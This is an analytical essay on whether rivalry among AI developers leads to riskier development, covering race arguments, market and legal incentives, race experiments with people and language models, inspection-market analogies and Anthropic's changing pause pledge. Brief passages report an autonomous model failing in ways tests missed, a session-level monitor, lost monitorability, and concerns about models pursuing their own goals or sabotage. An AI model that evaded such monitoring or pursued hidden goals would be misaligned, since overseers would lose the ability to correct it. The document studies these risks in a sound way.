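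A more general objection is that almost any developer can use the argument. If each leading company thinks it is more careful than its rivals, none of them stops, and each can then point to the others as proof that rivals will not slow down. Anthropic replies that it objects only to stopping alone. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the best solution is probably for third parties to judge the safety arguments of every relevant frontier developer. Karnofsky adds that he would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked like a real alternative.

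### What release can teach

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. It releases a series of gradually stronger systems and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, which made it sensible to treat early systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to justify. OpenAI says this is why it initially held back GPT-2, a language model, in 2019. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Society also gets time to adapt, because each improvement is fairly small.

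OpenAI described an example in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). The company reported that it had allowed limited internal use of a model built to work on its own for long periods, and that the model failed in ways existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then restored limited access. The company concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

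This is good evidence that use reveals faults that tests miss. But OpenAI learned this from a small, monitored deployment that it could halt at any time, so the case does not show that it would have learned more from a public release. OpenAI published the account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in had affected another company before OpenAI understood what was happening. TechRadar quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as promising that the company would "learn quickly and course correct", an approach that works for mistakes that people can undo.

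Iterative deployment also requires enough time between releases to learn from each one. Anthropic found that studies of biological risk took so long that more powerful models were available by the time researchers had results. A developer in that position is releasing models gradually without getting the benefit that is supposed to justify it. If learning is the reason for a release, the developer should wait until it has learned from that release before making the next one, even if a rival launches first.

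Miles Brundage, who worked on the release of GPT-2 at OpenAI, disputes the company's version of its history. He says GPT-2 did warrant caution at the time and that its release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment. On his account, holding a model back can be a step in a gradual release. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz also disagrees with several of OpenAI's key assumptions, although he thinks the company reasoned well from them.

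The argument from learning is stronger for unknown dangers than for known ones. A developer may need to release a model to discover faults nobody has imagined, but not to discover a fault already described in the system card, such as the loss of monitorability in GPT-6 Astra. A defender can reply that tests show that a danger exists but not how often it causes harm in ordinary use, which a limited release helps to measure. OpenAI accepts that a future model's risks may be unacceptable despite its benefits. It says it might then restrict the model to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself.

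### Whether markets and the law reward safety

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not usually race to sell untested medicines. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, asked whether the pressures that restrain other industries would restrain AI companies too. They identified three: customers avoid dangerous products or pay less for them, courts make companies compensate people they harm, and regulators set minimum standards. In established industries, these pressures make companies bear more of the cost of their own failures.

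Markets reward safety only under certain conditions. A company and its customers both have to know how safe its product is, and the customers have to prefer safer products. The company also has to expect to deal with customers and regulators long enough for its reputation to matter. Askell and colleagues doubted that AI meets these conditions. Customers cannot inspect a complex model, and even its developer struggles to predict its failures.

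They also saw gaps in the law. Much of the harm could fall on people who never bought the product, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company or insurer can pay. Regulators need detailed technical knowledge, and AI companies can move to countries with looser rules. If one system brought a sudden leap in capability, its owner might gain such a large advantage that customers and courts could do little to restrain it.

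Askell and colleagues concluded that developers may have to cooperate to be as careful as they would like. They thought cooperation would be more likely if developers trusted one another, gained a lot from everyone being careful and lost a lot if nobody was. It would also help if cheating brought little gain and careful companies lost little when others cheated. They presented this as an analysis of a pessimistic case, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. That advantage may not exist, since a company that enters a market later can learn from the pioneer's research and mistakes.

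*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which competition increases spending on safety. One developer sells access to an AI system to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The AI lowers an agency's costs, but it sometimes causes an accident, such as giving a customer bad legal advice, and the agency is fined or loses reputation. The developer first decides how much safety training to give the AI. The agencies then bargain over their fees, add safety training of their own if they wish, and compete for customers.

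An agency's cost per sale, before the fee, is

a + b/S^β,

where S is the total amount of useful safety training, a is what the cost would be with perfect training, b is the cost of imperfect training and β is how quickly more training reduces it. Let λ be the price of a unit of training, and A the amount of profit an agency loses for each unit by which its cost per sale rises. The agency then wants to minimise Ab/S^β + λS, which gives

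S = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

If the developer's training falls short of this level, the agency makes up the difference. If not, it adds nothing.

Competition makes A larger. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can attract customers from its rivals. It counts those sales as a gain, although the agencies as a group gain nothing when customers switch between them. Each agency therefore aims for more safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. With three agencies, β equal to 1 and services that are moderately good substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the formulas give a level about 29% higher. Adding agencies does not keep raising it, because each agency then sells less and its target for safety falls.

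The developer has a weaker incentive to train the AI. Its training makes the AI safer for every agency, but the developer gets only the share of the benefit that it can win in bargaining. In one example, the agencies pay by subscription, the developer has half the bargaining power, and its training carries over only partly to their work (again 0.5 on Tsoy's scale). If the agencies also do some training of their own, the developer does 0.5^(1/(1 − 0.5)), or a quarter, of the training that would maximise joint profit.

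Frontier developers correspond to the developer in Tsoy's model, so the model supports the market argument better for businesses that use AI than for the companies that build it. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and includes only one developer, so the model cannot show how rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic affects safety. In the model, legal minimum standards and higher fines increase safety training but reduce profits, and very strict rules could drive the developer out of the market. Someone who defends deployment by arguing that the law rewards safety has good reason to support such rules, provided they can be met.

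### Delay and rival states

President Trump has summed up the national case for speed as "whoever wins AI, wins". According to NDTV, he told AI leaders that American companies could not risk slowing down, and his main concern is China. Leavy (2026) sides with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. UA.News reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also rejects calls for a slowdown. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train new models, so it would lose orders if they trained fewer.

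Chinese AI developers are close behind American ones. Ten Chinese companies launched 16 models in September 2026, according to a Nikkei count cited by NDTV. Mozilla estimated in the same month that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Many of those open-weight models are Chinese. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a pause of more than about four months by American developers could end their lead.

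American companies might not keep their lead over Chinese developers. They accuse those developers of distillation, which means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. If the accusation is true, each public release in America helps Chinese companies catch up. The United States could then protect its lead better by developing a strong model and restricting access to it. National rivalry is therefore a stronger argument for training powerful systems than for releasing them widely. A supporter of release can answer that sales pay for the next model, and that a company that sold nothing would soon fall behind.

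A lead also helps safety only if the leader uses some of it to take precautions, as the leading team does in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. It isn't obvious that Chinese companies would be reckless in America's place. Tom's Hardware reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has set up a team for alignment and preparedness. China distrusts America too, and has called the American proposals for a slowdown a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

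The claim that delay leads to deaths starts from AI's possible benefits. OpenAI credits intelligence with most of humanity's improvements, including medicine, and expects AGI to solve problems that people have not. If a stronger model would lead to a cure sooner, delaying it would mean the deaths of some people who would otherwise have lived.

A rough calculation shows how much risk the benefits of earlier deployment could justify. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very optimistically, that AI would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived. Then 30 million people, or about 0.4% of the world's population, would die because of a six-month delay. But if the delay lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than about 0.4 percentage points, it would still, on average, save more of the people alive today than would die because of it. If AI would prevent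 a million deaths a year, a reduction of about 0.006 points would be enough.

Both sides could accept this arithmetic and still disagree about whether a delay would reduce the danger. Someone who expects rivals to carry on regardless may think one company's delay would achieve almost nothing, in which case even a small loss of life is a reason against it. But doctors and scientists could still use existing models during a delay, so they would lose only the extra good that the new model would have done.

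### Whether warnings serve the companies that give them

Developers often warn about AI while deploying it. Sceptics think this suits established companies, because the warnings may lead to rules that keep competitors out while their own products stay on sale. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, told Tom's Hardware that many views about AI safety are "very genuinely held". But he also thinks companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have little protection from cheaper rivals, and he warns against letting them form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, finds it suspicious that these companies called for a slowdown just as Chinese models were undercutting them on price. She thinks they have both safety concerns and commercial worries.

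David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, went further in 2025 and accused Anthropic of spreading fear to achieve regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules for their own benefit. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees, arguing that capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, whereas people are debating AI openly and are mostly wary of the industry. Business tends to lose influence over an issue as it becomes politically important.

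A company's motives don't determine whether a danger is real. They matter more for judging which rules to trust it with. The sceptics' case would be stronger if a company wanted strict rules for open-weight models and loose ones for its own, or if it issued stronger warnings whenever it lost customers. Their case would be weaker if the company supported rules that burdened it more than its smaller rivals, or if people with nothing to gain reached the same conclusions.

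There is some evidence on each side. In his November 2026 proposals, Amodei said that new federal rules should apply only to companies whose models are the most capable or close to it. He also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules. Those terms would burden Anthropic more than a start-up. But he left regulators to set the threshold, which could determine whether open-weight developers have to comply. A month earlier, a leaked draft of a bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress had drawn criticism, and one of its main lobbyists promised to revise the provisions on federal rules overriding state law.

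Askell and colleagues were writing at OpenAI about the dangers of competition in 2019, long before Chinese open-weight models threatened the company's sales. Commercial pressure may explain why executives now want governments to act, but not where the concern came from. Moving faster is not always in a developer's interest either. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that developers would benefit financially from a slowdown because each new model costs so much more than the last.

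### Telling belief from convenience

Suppose two companies both say they must stay at the frontier because less careful developers would otherwise set the pace. One believes this, while the other uses it as a respectable reason to do what it already wanted to do. The company that believes it should want to know whether the premises are true. It would offer to slow down if its rivals did, on terms they could check, and let outsiders compare its safeguards with theirs. The other company would have little reason to investigate, since it could only lose a useful argument.

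A company that believed this argument would also behave differently when ahead. It would use part of its lead for precautions, even if that reduced its revenue. The argument justifies keeping up with the leading developers, so that the company can study the newest systems and have some influence. That doesn't require building a long lead and using all of it to move faster, or releasing a model to everyone when a limited release would keep the company at the frontier.

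A responsible company would also be frank about the danger. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these safety policies in 2023, and he quotes its original advice for a company that decides to continue because others will. The company should first exhaust other ways of preventing the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and then tell its employees, board and the authorities that its work is no longer safe. Karnofsky would now use milder language, because the evidence rarely shows clearly when a model has become dangerous. But he says that if Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk system, it will have to explain publicly how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

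Anthropic has done some of what a developer that believed this view would do. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei wrote in October 2026 that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in November that it had delayed the main training of its next model until at least January to address safety and security concerns. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to work such as security and monitoring, although smaller research projects continued.

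Tech Trenches is sceptical of the later delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can confirm when training starts. Anthropic also released new versions of its models on 9 November while postponing a future one. The wait of at least six weeks is weaker evidence of belief than the four months for Mythos, which had a clearer commercial cost. It also suggests that Anthropic thinks it can pause alone for a while without letting the least careful developers set the pace. A company that believed the argument could say how many weeks it thought it could safely wait, and let an independent evaluator check its estimate of its lead and the date training resumed.

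## Does rivalry make people and firms take more risk?

Race models assume competitors will trade safety for speed, so they are not evidence that real people and firms do. Researchers have tested the idea with games in which people act for competing AI companies, and with records from industries where some firms face more competition than others. Evidence on AI developers themselves is thinner and comes mostly from press reports, remarks by outside evaluators and the dates when companies published their safety results.

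### An AI race between strangers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online, paired them and asked each to act for a company racing for "technological supremacy". In each round, the two players chose simultaneously between a Safe move, which took them one step forward, and an Unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's move, earnings and position. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

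Players also earned a small number of points each round. They got 1 each if both played Safe and 2 each if both played Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. At the end, the winner, but not the loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that had been Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

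In a nine-round race, the average length under these rules, two players who always play Safe each get 9 points plus half the prize, for a total of 59. A player who plays Unsafe just once against a rival who always plays Safe finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. With a maximum risk of 60%, that one move carries only a 6.7% risk of a setback and raises the player's expected earnings to about 103. But if both players always play Unsafe, they tie again and can expect only about 27 each. With a maximum risk of 10%, the same strategy gives them expected earnings of about 61 each, slightly more than if both had always played Safe. So only the higher levels of risk create a serious conflict between what is best for one player and what is best for both.

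Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also measured each person's general taste for risk by asking them to choose one of six gambles, and expected that choice to predict Unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. The table covers the 338 people in the main regressions.

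| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe moves after the first round | Participants from South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 67 |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 24 |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 58 |

Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference to how often people played Unsafe. They played it somewhat more often when the maximum was 10%, but the researchers added that group later, after the first results had departed from their model's predictions, and its members came from a different mix of countries. A simple comparison between the 10% group and either of the others only just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.049). The difference is no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, and that allow for the two players in a pair influencing each other.

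### What players responded to

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that people tended to answer an Unsafe move with an Unsafe move. In one of their fullest regressions, a rival's Unsafe move in the previous round raised a player's odds of playing Unsafe by about 90% (coefficient 0.640, p = 0.001), which would turn a 50% chance into about 65%. This estimate applies to players who had just played Safe and whose position relative to their rival was average.

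This is close to what developers describe when they say that rivals leave them little choice. However, the effect is less certain in the model that the researchers registered in advance, where the coefficient is 0.282 and just misses significance (p = 0.057). That model accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the race, so part of the larger estimate may reflect differences between pairs rather than players reacting to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these associations as cause and effect.

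The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, those further behind were more likely to play Unsafe next. This result was significant in a regression that controlled for the player's first move (p = 0.048) but not in one that didn't (p = 0.113). Among players who had just played Unsafe, the same regressions point slightly the other way, with those further ahead more likely to play Unsafe again. Players who opened with Unsafe also tended to play it later, but this result was also significant in only some versions of the regression. Together, these factors explained little of the variation in players' choices.

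The experiment's main limit is that every participant had a rival and could win the same prize. Fernández Domingos and Han varied how much risk a player ran but not the competition, so the study shows how people behave in a race but not how much the race itself changes their behaviour. To measure that, they needed a second group making similar choices without a rival, perhaps by moving alone towards a fixed prize. People in that group might still have played Unsafe quite often, since Unsafe moves paid more in every round.

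A setback in the game also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Players might have been more careful if a setback had also wiped out the other person's earnings, or less careful if they could have passed most of the loss on to someone else.

Other laboratory contests come closer to varying how much competition people face. According to Fernández Domingos and Han's review of them, people often take more risk when it improves their relative performance, when they have little chance of winning and when the winner takes more of the reward. But the effect depends on the rules, the player's standing and the player's earlier wins or losses. Few of these experiments involve a repeated race in which risks build up over time.

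### Language models as players

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in the same race. Over the first five rounds, people had played Unsafe 56% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 played Unsafe 22% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%.

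GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but it did not play like a person. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict the next move from the state of the race, to see what each population responded to. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the information the program used for people, 7% for GPT-5.4-nano, and 4% for GPT-5-nano. People also varied much more from one another than most of the models did from race to race.

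Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary game theory model, in which strategies that earn more spread through a population, did not predict human play well either. According to Pham and colleagues' reconstruction, the model's main setting predicts Unsafe play of 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9% at the three levels of risk, while the human figures were far closer together. Fernández Domingos and Han could fit the model to the human figures only by making earnings matter much less and adding more random variation, so the fit is weak evidence that people followed the model's strategies.

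Pham and colleagues also tried races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16.2%, 26.8% and 21.9% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 83.7%, 87.0% and 84.0%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players. But adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so these races cannot isolate the effect of having more competitors.

The models also may not have understood the game well. Pham and colleagues gave a comprehension test to a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the race only 22.2% of the time and expected payoffs only 16.7% of the time. A model can therefore make a plausible series of moves without understanding how they affect the race.

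Pham and colleagues told some models how much appetite for risk the executive they were playing had, on a six-level scale. Going from the lowest level to the highest raised Unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured taste for risk was almost unrelated to Unsafe play.

These results are very weak evidence of how firms behave. The game has no regulators, no communication between rivals and no harm to outsiders, and companies don't decide on releases by answering a short prompt. The results are more useful as a warning about simulated AI races. With the same rules, a researcher who used GPT-5-nano to represent companies would conclude that rivals mostly play safe, while one who used a Gemini model would conclude the opposite. A company that let an AI agent choose between speed and caution would face a similar problem, because the choice could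 depend heavily on the model and on a sentence in its instructions.

### When inspectors compete

Vehicle inspection offers better evidence on firms, because the number of competitors varies by place and sometimes over time. Many governments license private stations to test cars for pollution. The owner usually wants the car to pass, but other people breathe most of the exhaust from a car that should have failed. A station that applies the rules strictly can lose customers to a more lenient one.

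*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, so stations could not compete by charging less. The study compared stations with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, controlling for area and each car's make, model, age and mileage. Each additional rival was associated with a pass rate about 0.09 percentage points higher, against an average of 93%. That is about one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed.

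Stations choose where to open, so something else about crowded areas might explain the difference. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at where cheating should be most and least likely. Facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby stations. For cars from model year 2000 or earlier, whose tests are easier to manipulate, each rival added 0.25 points to the pass rate, while for newer cars the effect was close to zero. Stations in their first year responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. These patterns make it likely that competition led some stations to cheat, although the average effect was small. The effect persisted even though enforcement was fairly active: the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010 and revoked 66 licences.

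A study of Chile found a much larger effect. The government there decides how many firms may inspect cars in each area, and it added firms in 13 markets between 2013 and 2024. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) uses more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old to compare the same cars and firms before and after a rival arrived. The pass rate at existing firms rose by nearly 10 percentage points. For the emissions test alone, it rose by about 5 points from 90%, so firms failed about half as many cars on that test. Air pollution in those areas increased by about 20%, but the study found no effect on traffic accidents, possibly because drivers notice bad brakes themselves and drive carefully or have them repaired.

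This study's design is stronger than the New York comparison because it follows the same firms over time, but it is still not an experiment. The government mostly added firms where the number of cars was growing, and pass rates began to rise at least two quarters before the new firm opened. Barahona and colleagues suggest that existing firms knew a rival was coming and wanted a reputation for easy passes before it arrived.

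The effect was largest where the new firm ended a monopoly, and later entrants added little. This could explain the small effect in New York, where stations already had an average of 1.6 competitors within about two blocks. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, where several firms already competed, they also found almost no effect. If AI followed the same pattern, the biggest change would have come when the leading developer got its first serious rival, and another competitor now would make little difference. Gan's race model instead predicts that things keep getting worse as firms are added, at least up to four, so the model and this pattern imply different effects from a merger between leading developers.

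Barahona and colleagues found that false passes appeared in Chilean inspection markets as soon as there were two firms. Two firms in one market would have good reason to stay honest together, because they share a fixed number of customers and cheating puts their licences at risk. The researchers recommend giving each market to a single operator.

In one respect, inspection stations are more like the auditors of AI companies than the companies themselves. A developer that could choose among several auditors and mainly wanted a favourable report would be like a driver choosing where to have an old car inspected. Under the White House Accord, each company is to have an outside auditor. The evidence from vehicle inspection suggests that it matters who chooses the auditor and whether an auditor can lose the work for being strict.

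### When customers can see the quality

Competition can also make firms serve their customers better. In Chile, inspections took 26% less time on average after a rival entered. *Delegating environmental enforcement to private agents* (2024), a master's thesis on the same industry, counts shorter inspections as an improvement in service, but Barahona and colleagues could not tell whether stations were working faster or less carefully. Studies of shops offer clearer examples. Bennett and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Olivares and Cachon in which car dealers with more competitors kept more cars in stock, and a 2011 study by Matsa with a similar result for supermarkets. They also cite research that found the opposite among factories and other retailers.

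A shopper who sees an empty shelf can go elsewhere. AI customers can likewise reward precautions that protect them, but they have less reason to pay for precautions that protect outsiders. Vehicle inspection is a better comparison for dangers to outsiders, because the customer gains from a lenient inspection or at least loses nothing by it.

### When firms have less to lose

Competition may also affect risk by reducing the future profits that a firm would lose in a disaster. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this idea to explain why American banks began to get into serious trouble in the early 1980s, after deposit insurance had seemed to work well for decades. A bank's charter value is what the business is worth beyond the assets on its books. This value comes largely from the profits the bank can expect when competition is limited, and its owners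 lose it if the bank closes. Keeley hypothesized that growing competition had reduced charter values, so banks had less to lose and took more risk.

Suppose a bank's owners can take a gamble with an even chance of success. If it succeeds they gain 10, and if it fails the bank closes. They lose the 5 they have invested and the charter, while the government repays the depositors. With a charter worth 20, the gamble has an expected value of

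0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × (5 + 20) = −7.5,

so they refuse it. If competition has cut the charter's value to 2, the expected value is

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × (5 + 2) = 1.5,

and they accept.

In a 1988 working paper, Keeley studied 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986 and found that risk increased as charter values fell. However, interest rates and inflation also changed sharply in those years, and later research on charter value and bank risk has given mixed results.

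For AI developers, this reasoning partly conflicts with the race models, in which a large prize makes firms hurry. Keeley's account, where large future profits make a firm careful, applies to profits the firm already has, while the race models apply to profits it still has to win. A developer with loyal customers and a secure lead has a lot to protect, but one whose customers are leaving for a cheaper model has less to lose and more to gain from a risky release.

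Evidence from airlines gives some support to the idea that financially weak firms are less safe. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the finances and safety records of 35 large passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and incidents, especially if they were small. But Rose studied profits, not the number of competitors, and profits can also fall because of fuel prices or a recession. The study therefore supports only the second step in the argument that competition lowers profits and low profits lead to more accidents.

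BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes Madsen's study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. The likelihood of an accident fell by 7% for every 10% by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction. One explanation is that managers close to a target are the most tempted to save a little on safety to reach it, perhaps without quite realising it. If that also applies to AI, a struggling developer may be less of a worry than a successful one that is a few weeks from a promised launch.

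### Whether AI developers have cut testing short

If rivalry makes AI developers take more risk, they would probably test less thoroughly when a competitor is close. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with months for earlier ones. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the testing and linked the change to pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

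Some outside evaluators have had little time with important models. METR, an evaluation organisation, tested OpenAI's o3 model before its release in April 2025 and wrote that it had done so in a "relatively short time". Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra in 2026. For comparison, OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in 2023. The evaluators' accounts do not show how long OpenAI's own staff spent testing the later models, or why outsiders got so little time. A developer might limit access to protect its secrets, or because it finishes the model shortly before launch.

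The claim that competition was the reason comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. They may well be right, since insiders hear things that never appear in a system card. But testers often want more time than they get, and they may not know why executives chose a release date.

The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 raises the same difficulty. Two months later, The Washington Post reported allegations by employees that OpenAI had squeezed the model's safety testing into a single week. It also reported that staff had been invited to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI partly disputed the allegations, saying that it had not cut corners but acknowledging that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The launch came one day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI may have picked that day to take attention from Google, but that would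 not show that it would have tested the model for longer without Google's event.

Anyone can check whether a safety report came out late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published a model card, a short account of the model's testing and limits, about three weeks later. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. In both cases, people could use the model before they could read about its safety tests. The companies may still have done the tests before release, so a late report is better evidence of weak transparency than of weak testing.

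No one seems to have measured testing time consistently across developers and releases, in 2026 or earlier. The scattered evidence from 2026 is mixed. Apollo's three-day testing period was very short, but OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some work that year to improve safeguards.

The number of days is also a poor measure of how thorough the testing was. A team that once took 60 days to run 100 tests by hand might now run 1,000 automatically in 10 days. Other work is harder to speed up, such as laboratory trials with human volunteers or an expert's search for new attacks. One GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that testers found some of the model's dangerous abilities only after two months. Automation would not necessarily have found them sooner, because someone has to suspect an ability before writing a test for it.

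To find out whether rivalry shortens testing, a researcher would need to know when the final version of each release was ready, how much work testers did on it, and when the company learned of a competing launch. If companies tested less after such news, but did not test less on similar models when there was no such news, rivalry would be the likely cause. Developers already have these records and could show them to an auditor without publishing them.

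## Can one firm hold back on its own?

A developer can decide to wait even if it expects its rivals to continue. In Gan's model, a firm that waits alone achieves only about a quarter of the safety gain of a shared rule, and it falls behind its rivals. Anthropic nevertheless promised in 2023 to stop if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, and the promise remained in its policy for more than two years. Since then, several developers have also delayed or withheld particular models, mostly without having promised to do so.

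### Anthropic's pause pledge

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk "below acceptable levels", as it later restated the commitment. The promise applied regardless of what rivals did, with an exception for extreme emergencies.

The policy used a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Models of the time needed ASL-2 safeguards, and a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would need ASL-3. If Anthropic built such a model before the stricter safeguards were ready, it would have to stop. Anthropic also promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, which would have set the rules for the next level before any model needed them.

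At first, Anthropic followed the policy closely enough to report small breaches. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some evaluations without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. At the same time, it loosened one rule. A model that could copy itself and survive without human help would no longer automatically need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, only more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic had concluded that such abilities, at the level it had first set, did not justify those safeguards.

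Anthropic more quietly dropped its promise to define the next level. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had not kept its promise to define ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and referred to the October 2024 revision. However, Anthropic's own record of changes lists the decision under March 2025, two months before the release. Anthropic explained there that dangerous abilities do not fall neatly into levels, so it would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

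Anthropic later told Obsolete that its policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. But in 2023 it had also promised tests that would give warning before a model reached those thresholds, and the tests were missing. This gap was more serious than the missing label. A company that chooses its warning tests in advance may have to act on a result it dislikes, whereas waiting lets it choose them knowing what it would lose by stopping.

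By early 2026, the pledge was closer to being tested. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had done so. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, the company replaced the policy with a version that had no threshold for entry-level research.

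Anthropic may have dropped a promise that was about to require a lot of work. But it had already done much of that work by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. The new policy also calls for evidence against sabotage once models have enough access and independence to attempt it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that the company would not help anyone by stopping training models, and that promises to act alone made little sense while competitors rushed ahead. In its policy, Anthropic called this a collective action problem and wrote that it "cannot commit to following" its industry recommendations if it is the only company doing so.

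For models that could dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic plans to do much less on its own than it recommends for the industry as a whole. It plans to log all its critical development work, search the logs for signs of trouble and run ambitious security projects. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that not even a powerful state or a company's own chief executive could use such a model to make a catastrophe significantly more likely.

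Critics replied that the promise was never binding if the company could rewrite it. Obsolete had already asked in 2025 what a commitment means if a company can walk it back without public scrutiny. Some of Anthropic's defenders agree that the company was always free to revise its policy. A revocable promise can still restrain a company if breaking it would lose the company enough trust, staff or sales. Anthropic faced criticism in February, but within nine months it completed the largest stock-market listing on record, so the damage seems to have been modest. GovAI's judgement was mixed because it thought both the new risk reports and the weaker commitments might spread.

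The pledge lasted 29 months, and Anthropic is not publicly known to have paused for long under it. Its removal is good evidence that Anthropic did not want to bind itself to a costly pause, but does not show whether the company could have survived one.

Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether to go ahead. If their case relies heavily on the danger from other companies' models, the board and Anthropic's trust must also approve the report. About once a year, an outside organisation checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. Anthropic has no duty to pause except in the situations involving competitors described in the policy's appendix.

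In November 2026, Amodei made a broader promise in passing. He believes people can build AI safely, and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes this, or why he expects to notice in time if he is wrong.

### What developers have held back

Developers have held back quite often without a binding pledge. The main cases from 2025 and 2026 are in the table.

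| Date | What the company held back | Stated reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Anthropic: release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Possible help with biological weapons | About 10 days |
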